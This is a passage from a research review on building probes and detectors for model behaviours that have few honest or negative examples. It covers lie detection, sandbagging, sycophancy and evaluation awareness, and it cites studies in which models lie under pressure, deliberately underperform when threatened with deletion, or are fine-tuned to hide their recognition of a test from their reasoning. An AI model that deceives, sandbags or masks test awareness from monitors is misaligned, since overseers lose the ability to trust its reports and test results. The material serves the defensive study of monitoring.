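where Y is the outcome, do(A = a) means setting the attribute to a, and the outer average is over texts that have the attribute. It leaves out any influence that politeness has by changing the content in C.

Nobody labels which words belong to C, so Gui and Veitch instead train a language model to predict two numbers from the full text: Q₀, the expected outcome without the attribute, and Q₁, the expected outcome with it. In their causal model, these two numbers contain all the information from C that the adjustment needs. They should not reflect the polite wording, because it adds no further information to either prediction.

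One could simply average Q₁ − Q₀ over the texts with the attribute, but any error in the predictions then goes straight into the estimate. The usual confidence interval is valid only if the prediction error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is too much to expect of a large neural network. Gui and Veitch's estimator uses the texts without the attribute to correct Q₀:

(1/n₁) Σ [Aᵢ − (1 − Aᵢ) gᵢ / (1 − gᵢ)] (Yᵢ − Q₀(Xᵢ))

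Here n₁ is the number of texts with the attribute and gᵢ is the propensity given Q₀ and Q₁. The factor g/(1 − g) is the weight epidemiologists use to estimate the effect in the treated. With this correction, the prediction error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). For 10,000 texts, this relaxes the required error from roughly 0.01 to roughly 0.1.

The test used 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, and the attribute was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars. Its propensity was 0.6 for CDs and 0.8 for other music products, so it was common but far from universal. The true effect was 0 or 1, depending on the setting. The average error was 0.08 to 0.56 for the outcome model alone and 0.002 to 0.11 for the corrected estimator. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect at most 2% of the time without the correction and 57% to 87% of the time with it.

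### Hiding part of the text

The polite wording does not always drop out in practice. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, ran Gui and Veitch's estimator on other Amazon reviews, 87% of them positive. Only 2% to 6% of the estimated propensities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, because the network had encoded the attribute it was supposed to ignore. Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on how much overlap can survive in that case. If the best possible classifier makes errors at rate R when it predicts the attribute from the network's representation, then

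Pr(α ≤ propensity ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R/α

With an error rate of 1% and α = 0.1, at most a tenth of the texts have usable overlap.

To fix this, they mask the words that define the attribute, such as "loved" and "hated", while the network trains. This raised the share of propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 to 87–98%, and the estimates had the smallest mean squared error in three of four settings. Erasing everything that predicts the attribute works less well. In a separate simulation, it gave the same bias as no adjustment (0.110), because confounders also predict the attribute and so are erased too.

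The overlap improved partly because training penalised propensities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. For a nearly universal behaviour, this penalty would make the overlap look better than it is. If the behaviour rate is 98%, correct propensities must average 0.98, so at most 20% of them can be 0.9 or lower. Masking can remove an apparent violation of overlap, but it can't create texts in which the behaviour is absent.

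*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) takes a similar approach to doctors' notes, keeping only the words that matter for the adjustment. The treatment is outside the text, but long notes contain so many irrelevant details that a network can still find patterns that seem to predict it. The method selects a small set of words and checks whether the remaining errors in predicting treatment and outcome are related. If they are, the selection has left out something important, though unrelated errors don't prove that it is complete.

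In simulations based on notes on sepsis patients, the method reduced the share of propensities below 0.03 or above 0.97 from about 30% to 11%. Inverse-weighted estimates still had an average error of 0.70, compared with 1.19 and 1.39 for two earlier methods.

Keeping less of the text has a cost, which Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, express as a bound on the bias:

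bias² ≤ σ² ν² C_Y² C_D²

The two constants limit how much the omitted text could improve the outcome model and the weights. The outcome model's mean squared error is σ², and the average squared weight is ν². A fuller description of the text lowers σ² but tends to raise ν², because it predicts the attribute better.

### One rewrite and two

Instead of adjusting, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, produce the missing text. They ask GPT-4o to rewrite each answer so that it loses the attribute, or gains it, and to change nothing else. The reward model then scores both versions. For an answer y with the attribute, the comparison is

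R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward and Re(y, 0) is the rewrite without the attribute.

But the rewriter does change other things. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, for example, whatever the instruction. Reber and colleagues therefore ask it to rewrite the rewrite and put the attribute back, then compare the two rewritten versions:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Both versions now have corrected typos, so the correction no longer affects the difference. If an answer lacks the attribute, the procedure adds it and then removes it. Averaging the difference over the answers that originally had the attribute gives the effect in the treated, and averaging it over the others gives the effect in the untreated. The overall effect is a weighted average of the two.

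In the paper's film review example, the attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. Reber and colleagues added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel.

| Review | Original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has added typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

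Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if the reward model penalised vowels. With one rewrite, the estimates are −2.0 for the review with typos and 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. With two rewrites, they are 0 and −0.1 respectively, an average of −0.05.

The method rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution in both directions, so that it is no more likely to fix typos when adding the attribute than when removing it. The side effects must also add to the reward independently of the attribute and of everything the rewriter leaves alone. If r(1) and r(0) are the rewards with and without the attribute, and e₁ and e₂ are the contributions of the side effects after one and two rewrites, the comparison is

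[r(1) + e₂] − [r(0) + e₁]

Since e₁ and e₂ have the same average, the expected difference is r(1) − r(0).

The first assumption fails if side effects accumulate. Suppose each rewrite makes an answer slightly more formal and so raises its reward by c. For an answer with the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate is too low by c and the double-rewrite estimate is too high by c, so the second rewrite reverses the bias without reducing it. The effect of correcting typos doesn't accumulate, because the first rewrite leaves none to correct.

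### Tests of double rewriting

Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel test with different numbers of typos. As typos increased, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite became more negative, while those from the double rewrite stayed near zero. The test suits the method well because a rewriter fixes typos whichever direction it rewrites in.

Another test comes closer to the problem of missing negatives. It used a classifier of positive and negative sentiment as the "reward model" and measured the effect of length on its score, which should be about zero. Half the reviews were long in every version of the data, but the link between length and sentiment grew stronger from one version to the next. In the last version, every positive review was long and every negative one was short, so the data contained no short positive reviews. The simple comparison gave a badly wrong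 estimate. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

Unlike weighting, rewriting can supply the missing short positive reviews. Estimating the effect in the treated requires only texts that have the attribute, so the method could be used even if every text had it, although Reber and colleagues did not test that case.

For leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of simple comparisons. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so this conclusion depends on the two assumptions.

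Some attributes are also hard to rewrite. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". *RewardExplainer* (2026), a later method for explaining reward models, checks whether an attribute applies to an answer before rewriting it.

### Training a probe on rewrites

To train a detector, a developer could take 9,800 transcripts with an unwanted behaviour and have a language model rewrite each one without it. If the originals are the positives and the rewrites are the negatives, a probe can separate them by detecting signs of rewriting instead of the behaviour.

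Detectors learn such cues easily. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), detectors of rewritten papers had median detection rates of at least 96.6% across the model versions in their training data. But detectors trained only on the 11 versions released before GPT-5 caught about 27% of GPT-5's rewrites.

Other cues carry over from one rewriter to another. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) trained models to find restatements of maths problems and tested them on restatements written by Gemini. A model trained on Qwen's restatements ranked the right one first 62% of the time, compared with 17% for a model trained on edits by algebra software. On problems that people had published in two languages, these models scored 66% and 57% respectively, and the same model without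 either kind of training scored 85%. Testing a probe on a different rewriter's text may therefore fail to expose the shortcut.

The shortcut can greatly reduce a probe's AUROC on real transcripts. Suppose the behaviour shifts the activations by one standard deviation in one direction, and the rewriter's style shifts them by three in another. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference-of-means probe trained on originals and single rewrites has an AUROC of Φ(√10/√2) = 0.99 on data of the same kind. On real transcripts, neither class has the rewriter's style, so only the behaviour separates them and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/√20) = 0.59.

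Double rewriting would give the probe

θ = (1/N) Σ [a(Re(Re(xᵢ, 0), 1)) − a(Re(xᵢ, 0))]

where a(x) is the average activation on text x. If the rewriter's style is equally strong in both versions, it cancels. In the example, the AUROC is then 0.76 on the rewritten data and also on real transcripts. The probe looks worse in its own test but works better in use.

No one seems to have published a probe trained this way, and it could fail in several ways. The rewriter's style may get stronger with each pass, in which case the probe can learn to detect how many times a text was rewritten. The rewriter may also restore a behaviour differently from how it removed it. A model trained to be honest might remove a lie cleanly but restore it with a hedge, or refuse to restore it.

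A difference-of-means probe requires only that the side effects have the same average in both versions, but a neural network could pick up on any other difference in their distribution, such as more varied wording after the second rewrite.

The probe is trained on the monitored model's activations as it reads text written entirely by the rewriter, and these may not show what happens when the model decides to misbehave. If the behaviour depends on what the model knew or intended, changing the words may not remove it.

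A developer can check for the rewriter's influence without any negatives by comparing the probe's scores on the original texts and their twice-rewritten versions. Both should show the behaviour, so a sound probe should score them about equally. An AUROC well above or below 0.5 between the two suggests that the probe has learned the rewriter's style, or that the second rewrite failed to restore the behaviour. Reber and colleagues made the same comparison with reward scores and found a clear shift. A probe that passes this check may still fail to detect the behaviour, and setting its threshold still requires real exceptions.

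### Minimal edits and freshly written negatives

A language model that rewrites only one passage can leave noticeable signs of the edit, even though smaller edits would seem to leave less room for side effects. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model found the part of an answer that met a requirement and rewrote it to violate that requirement. Four models told the altered answers from the originals with 79% to 94% accuracy. The paper attributes this to abrupt changes of tone and broken references at the edges of the edit, though an obvious violation would also make the task easy.

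Minimal edits may also offer too little variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) allowed larger changes when they generated reviews with the opposite sentiment. In some settings, classifiers trained with these looser rewrites outperformed those trained with manual edits.

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) wrote their negatives from scratch in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*. They studied detectors of bad arguments, such as a climate argument that cites a talk-show host as an authority. A good negative here is an argument that cites a real climatologist, because it uses the same pattern of reasoning correctly. Two annotators found only 3 such negatives in a sample of 183 supposedly valid texts from four existing datasets. Most of the 183 were off-topic remarks, bare opinions or arguments of unrelated kinds.

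Singh and colleagues rejected minimal edits because these keep both the original's words and its pattern of reasoning. If a detector flags the edited text, we can't tell whether it is responding to the words or the pattern. Instead, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new valid arguments on the same topic, one with the same pattern and one with a different pattern. As with double rewriting, both texts being compared then have the generator's style.

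One classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid texts in its own dataset and flagged 58.9% of the new arguments with the same pattern. It assigned the same-pattern arguments to the original type of fallacy 40.9 percentage points more often than arguments with a different pattern. Gemini wrote both sets, so the generator's style can't explain that difference. Most of the flags were errors, since human annotators judged 67 of 72 sampled same-pattern arguments to be valid.

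Comparing the two sets was also more reliable than using the false-alarm rate alone. Qwen3.6-27B, which had no special training for the task, flagged 32.5% of the dataset's valid texts and 33.0% of the new same-pattern arguments, so there was no sign of a problem in its false-alarm rate. But it assigned the original type of fallacy to same-pattern arguments 25.5 percentage points more often than to the others.

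Singh and colleagues used the new arguments only for testing, so their results don't show that training on those arguments would help. For prompt injection, training on harmless look-alikes reduced false alarms, but mainly for the template the look-alikes imitated.

To train a detector of a nearly universal behaviour, a developer could have one generator write two fresh answers to each prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. Neither answer would have awkward joins or wording left over from editing, and both would have been through the generator once, so the probe could not distinguish them by the number of rewrites. But the two answers can differ in many ways besides the behaviour, and any difference that recurs across prompts, such as longer answers when the behaviour is absent, would give the probe a new shortcut.

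## Lie detection: contrast made by instructing the model to be honest or to lie

The easiest way to get honest answers from a dishonest model is to instruct it to be honest, which takes one sentence. The monitored model can write the answers itself, so the data doesn't pick up another model's style. But the honest and dishonest examples then have different instructions, and a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

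Most later work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They tried two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

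Setting the probe's threshold on unrelated chat is convenient when a behaviour is nearly universal, because such chat is plentiful. But it doesn't show how often the probe flags honest answers in situations where the model usually lies.

### Training pairs that contain no lies

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use one system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and another that says "deceptive" instead of "honest". They add the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", after each prompt and drop its last five tokens so that the remaining text doesn't show whether the statement is true. They then train a logistic regression probe to predict which prompt came before the statement. Bajwa and Poesio use an unfinished sentence about Pluto in much the same way.

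The model never lies in this training data. The labels show only whether it was instructed to be honest or to lie, and the method assumes that a model told to deceive is in much the same internal state as one that deceives without being told to.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma-2-9B to see which choices mattered. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the set of statements only 2.5%. The default wording had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test datasets. On one part of MASK it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised that to 0.697, but the researchers chose this wording based on its test results. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, but they need honest examples from the same situations.

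The default probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one MASK case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully when asked whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that their probe depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception and not only on whether the response is deceptive (quoted in Jayabahu, 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*).

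*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a different problem, found when replicating the 2025 probe. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With that corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

Instructed contrast can still work fairly well for detecting spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had another model judge which responses were deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on these responses, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. But when the task was to distinguish fabrication, omission and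 honesty, the probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

### Detectors trained on the models' own lies

One explanation for poor generalisation is that the training lies are unnatural. If the monitored model didn't write them, a detector may learn features that real lies don't have. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic, tested this with on-policy lies, which the models wrote themselves. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, using 12 settings that put models under some kind of pressure. For example:

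- A chess model whose system prompt threatens deletion if its rating exceeds 1200 chooses the worse of two moves.
- A public-relations representative denies a conviction that the model confirms when asked neutrally.
- A model copies a wrong answer marked with a star, then justifies the answer without mentioning the star.

As in MASK, an answer given under pressure counted as a possible lie if it contradicted the model's answer to a neutral question. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them. This revision rate supports the argument in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

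The rate of lying depended heavily on the setting. In the sandbagging settings, where a model underperforms on purpose or denies an ability it has, every model lied more than 76% of the time. In the sycophancy settings, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, models lied less than about 32% of the time.

The detectors in this study were Gemma 3 models, not probes. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned them to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half the types of lie, with equal numbers of lies and truths, and tested on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

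Detectors transferred better to lies that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. Training on false claims of being unable to produce ASCII art helped detect sandbagging at chess, which also involves a claimed inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost entirely missed sandbagging, even though it was the most common lie in the study. A developer whose model nearly always sandbags therefore can't rely on a detector trained in settings where honest answers are easier to find.

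These results weaken the idea that unnatural lies explain poor generalisation, since using natural ones didn't solve the problem. Unnatural lies could still contribute, particularly for probes, which Hopkins and colleagues didn't train. The lies were also natural only in that the models wrote them, which doesn't remove differences between the prompts. In the chess example, the honest answer follows a prompt about a strong player and the dishonest one follows a threat of shutdown, so a detector can succeed by recognising the threat.

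Hopkins and colleagues offer other explanations. A model that follows a star may not have access to the reason for its choice, and so may be making up a reason instead of hiding the real one. Some lies may be reflexes, and playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes. In any of these cases, the activations may contain no sign of lying for a detector to learn.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood failed to detect sycophantic lies, but probes trained on every kind did well on all of them. A general direction for truth therefore seems to exist, but finding it required examples of each kind. Sycophancy was closer to the other kinds in base models, before they were trained to be assistants. If that training also makes flattery nearly universal, instructed lies about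 topics such as whales may be a particularly poor substitute for the missing contrast.

### Text that announces the behaviour

A probe may also depend on text that reveals the behaviour, such as a system prompt that tells the model to underperform or written reasoning in which the model plans to do so. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, and found that filtering out such text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a scale of 100.

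They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. Probes on these models had AUROCs of 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. This comparison is harder to interpret than the filtering test because the models differ as well as the text. A model trained to give wrong answers may no longer work out the right ones, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect. Still, these models are closer to the case of a nearly universal behaviour, which usually has no system prompt asking for it.

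Cooney and colleagues saw a similar drop in models fine-tuned to lie. The balanced accuracy of the instructed-pair probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, but its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, so a badly placed threshold accounts for part of the drop in balanced accuracy.

### Instruction, obedience or role-play

Jayabahu shows that a probe can learn entirely the wrong thing. In a simple game, a model sees a secret bit (0 or 1) and earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The probe is meant to read the true bit from the model's activations. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so training only on ally conversations can't determine which of the two the probe learns.

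On Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 when scored as detectors of the answer the game calls for. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though they also had about twice as many examples. The model's activations contained the true bit, but the conversations with allies didn't distinguish it from the answer the game calls for.

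Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't expose the problem. In another version of the game, two probes each classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

Jayabahu also trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, followed by inserted answers that didn't state the bit. These answers couldn't be lies, but the probes still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. With new games and new wordings, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95. A probe can therefore do very well on instructed pairs without detecting lying.

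The formatting test by von Klinski and colleagues showed that probes may also take a shortcut by detecting whether the model is obedient rather than whether it is lying. They suspect this happens because a model trained to be honest breaks a rule when it lies.

To test whether the eight earlier probes were detecting role-play, von Klinski and colleagues placed a truthful answer and a false one under the same system prompt, such as one telling the model to be a flat-earther. Many of the probes failed, and they did worse than when each answer kept its original prompt. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts. They included answers that conflict with an instruction, so that the truthful answer was not always the obedient one. This probe separated truth from falsehood best overall and passed the tests that the earlier probes had failed.

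### A model that misleads without instruction

Suppose a model misleads users in 98% of its answers on some topic. The misleading answers need no instruction, so a developer asks 1,000 questions twice, once as usual and once with an instruction to be honest. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "told to lie" and "lied" agree. Adapted to this case, "not told to be honest" agrees with "misleading" on a share of answers equal to

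½ [(1 − d₁) + d₀]

where d₁ is the rate of misleading answers with the instruction and d₀ is the rate without it. If the instruction always works, the share is ½(1 + 0.98) = 0.99. A detector that only checks for the instruction then has an AUROC of 0.99 on the 2,000 answers. On the 1,000 ordinary answers, which are the ones it will have to monitor, its AUROC is 0.5.

If the instruction works only 60% of the time, the agreement falls to 0.79, and the instructed runs contain 600 honest answers and 400 misleading ones. A probe trained on these runs alone can't use the instruction to tell honest answers from misleading ones, because it is present in both. An honesty instruction that sometimes fails is therefore more useful for training a detector than one that always works.

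Comparing repeated runs of the same question keeps the probe from learning which questions the instruction works on. But within the instructed runs, every honest answer obeys the instruction and every misleading answer disobeys it. To separate lying from disobedience, the developer can add runs in which the model is told to mislead:

| Case | Misleading? | Honesty instruction absent? | Disobedient? |
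|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt, misleading answer | yes | yes | no |
| Told to be honest, honest answer | no | no | no |
| Told to be honest, misleading answer | yes | no | yes |
| Told to mislead, misleading answer | yes | yes | no |
| Usual prompt, honest answer | no | yes | no |

A probe for misleading answers should give high scores to the three cases marked "yes" in the first column and low scores to the other two. The honest answers to the usual prompt are the most direct test, but there are only 20. The AUROC on answers to that prompt would have a standard error of 0.065 for a probe that performs at chance, so this test can catch a gross failure but can't show that a probe is good.

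### Censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3 models as a natural case, because their Chinese developer trained them to censor political topics. The models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The behaviour is not near-universal in this test, because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully.

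Three methods got honest answers more reliably than a system prompt telling the model to be completely honest: leaving out the usual chat formatting, putting 16 factual questions and answers before the real question, and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. None of the methods tested eliminated false answers.

The more reliable methods have a drawback for training a probe because they change the format, the context length or the model's weights, which makes honest answers differ more from ordinary ones than a short instruction would. The factual examples may not work by encouraging honesty, since unrelated chat in the same position also made answers more honest.

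Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes on instructed pairs of unrelated facts and applied them to the censored models' ordinary answers. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the probe did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer, presented as if another model had written it. On Qwen3-32B, the probe did worse. Asking the model to judge its answers this way came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model, so a developer should probably try it before training a probe. The researchers chose the wording of the instructions and the layer partly by how well the probes did on similar answers, which helped the probes' results but requires labelled examples of both classes.

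### Checking what the probe has learned

Even without any honest exceptions, a developer can test whether a probe is responding to the instruction. The developer places the same neutral, off-topic sentence after the usual prompt and after the honesty instruction. If the probe scores the two copies very differently, it is responding to the instruction. Leaving the instruction's tokens out of the average doesn't prevent this, because activations at later tokens still depend on the instruction.

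Another option is to generate honest answers with the honesty instruction, then remove the instruction and have the model read those answers under the usual prompt. Both classes then have the same prompt, as in von Klinski and colleagues' test with personas. But a model that misleads 98% of the time would rarely have written the honest answers under that prompt, so a probe could learn to detect text to which the model assigns low probability.

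Von Klinski and colleagues also test whether a probe detects truth or only how likely the model is to give an answer. They show a model examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, until a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. For a model that already misleads, the developer instead needs false answers that the model would be unlikely to give, such as an invented date that doesn't fit its usual story. If the probe scores these as honest, it has learned what the model usually says about the topic, not whether an answer is true.

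## Evaluation awareness: written prompt pairs and steered activations

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines safety testing because the model may behave better in a test than elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

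If a model recognises nearly every safety test, a developer training a detector for this recognition has almost no transcripts of tests the model didn't recognise. The developer could use ordinary chats as the contrasting examples, but they also differ from tests in topic, format and wording, and the detector could learn those differences instead.

The labels are uncertain too. A transcript shows a leaked file, but it may not show that the model recognised a test. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle whether it did, and the question itself hints at a test. Researchers therefore often label every benchmark prompt "evaluation" and every chat "deployment" (ordinary use), although a prompt's source doesn't establish how the model interpreted it.

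### How often models recognise tests

Rates of evaluation awareness vary widely with the model, the test and the method. Claude Opus 4.6 identified many more tests when asked than it mentioned unprompted, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, identified 12.5% when asked and mentioned 11.0% unprompted. In LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, about 61% of Kimi-K3's transcripts refer to the grader, the reference solution or how the test was made. The figure is 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

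Many open models rarely mention testing. Heidari and colleagues gave six of them 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK, and a judge model found signs of evaluation awareness in 0.2% to 6.1% of answers. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports near-zero rates for most open models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates in frontier models, though the researchers could see only part of most models' reasoning.

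*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides the clearest example of near-universal recognition. It describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 99.9% from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 14.8% of ordinary chats. It mostly follows the cues of an exam question rather than suspicion about a user's motives, which appeared more often in the original model's output on safety tests.

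### A probe trained on questions about testing

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained the main probe in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* on written pairs, similar to the instructed pairs used for lie detection. Both prompts in a pair ask Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether it is being evaluated, but one continues with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". The probe is the average difference in activations at that letter.

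The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816 on a second dataset, the oversight questions of the Situational Awareness Dataset. A probe made from "yes" and "no" answers without the questions reached 0.682, so more than half of the improvement over guessing may have little to do with testing. The 0.816 is also slightly inflated, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same dataset to choose the best of 80 layers.

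The poster *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness* reports that the probe classed 77.8% of the prompts from deception tests as test-like. The share ranged from 37% for a set of short scenarios about lying to 100% for a scenario about insider trading.

This 77.8% is not a recognition rate. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 69% of the test prompts and 14% of the deployment prompts in the second dataset. If those rates carried over, and the model recognised a share p of the deception tests, the probe would flag

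0.14 + 0.55p

of them, which is at most 69%. The probe's error rates therefore seem to have changed between datasets, and correcting for the change would take deception tests with known labels.

### Benchmark format

The second dataset's test and deployment prompts are also easy to tell apart without a model's activations. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts alone and reached an AUROC of 0.993. This score isn't directly comparable to that of Nguyen and colleagues' probe, because the classifier learned from the dataset's labels and the probe did not. But a probe can do well on this dataset by responding to format.

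Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and format separately. She used standard benchmark questions, conversational test items from a dialogue benchmark, ordinary user requests, and user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Most earlier probes compare only benchmark questions with ordinary requests. Devbunova trained one set of probes on that comparison, after matching the lengths of the prompts, and another on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classed as evaluation:

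| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

If the four groups count equally, the standard probe's balanced accuracy is 51%, about the same as guessing. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure, not style.

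Training on all four groups raises the balanced accuracy to 98%, but this doesn't prove that the new probe detects evaluation. The held-out prompts came from the same four sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's style. Neither probe classed any harmful request from two safety benchmarks as evaluation. A probe that has learned to recognise exam-style prompts is therefore of little use to a developer interested in safety tests.

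Models have the same weakness when asked directly whether a prompt is an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well open models classify Devbunova's prompts. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC was 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, because it called nearly everything in benchmark format an evaluation.

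The wording of the training pairs also affects the probe's direction. Noël paired six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of announcing ordinary use, keeping the tasks identical. Probe directions from different combinations had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while directions from one combination on different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995. Depending on the combination, larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more or less aware of testing than smaller ones. Using more wordings, rather than more tasks, would fix this, and Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs at least nine wordings.

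### Contrast within the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can supply negatives without any chats. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) had a judge model mark passages in which three reasoning models considered whether the user was testing them. These passages were the positives, and the negatives were passages of plain task reasoning from transcripts without such remarks. Linear probes told the two apart with 93% to 95% accuracy. The three models mentioned testing in 7% to 23% of transcripts, so the behaviour was far from universal.

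*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) takes both groups from the same transcripts, comparing the sentences that mention a test with all the others. The models mentioned testing in 12.6% to 51.8% of transcripts, but this comparison would work even at 100%, like a self-controlled study in medicine. It also has the same limitation. It cancels out any recognition that is present from the first token, leaving only the difference between writing about tests and writing about something else.

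The model that prints a section sign can be used to test such probes, because the sign labels each prompt. The researchers built ten probes on the original Qwen3.5-27B and used them to predict the sign in the fine-tuned version. The best, trained on marked passages of reasoning, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks and was no better than chance on two of them. Four probes built from written prompt pairs had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

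### Steering

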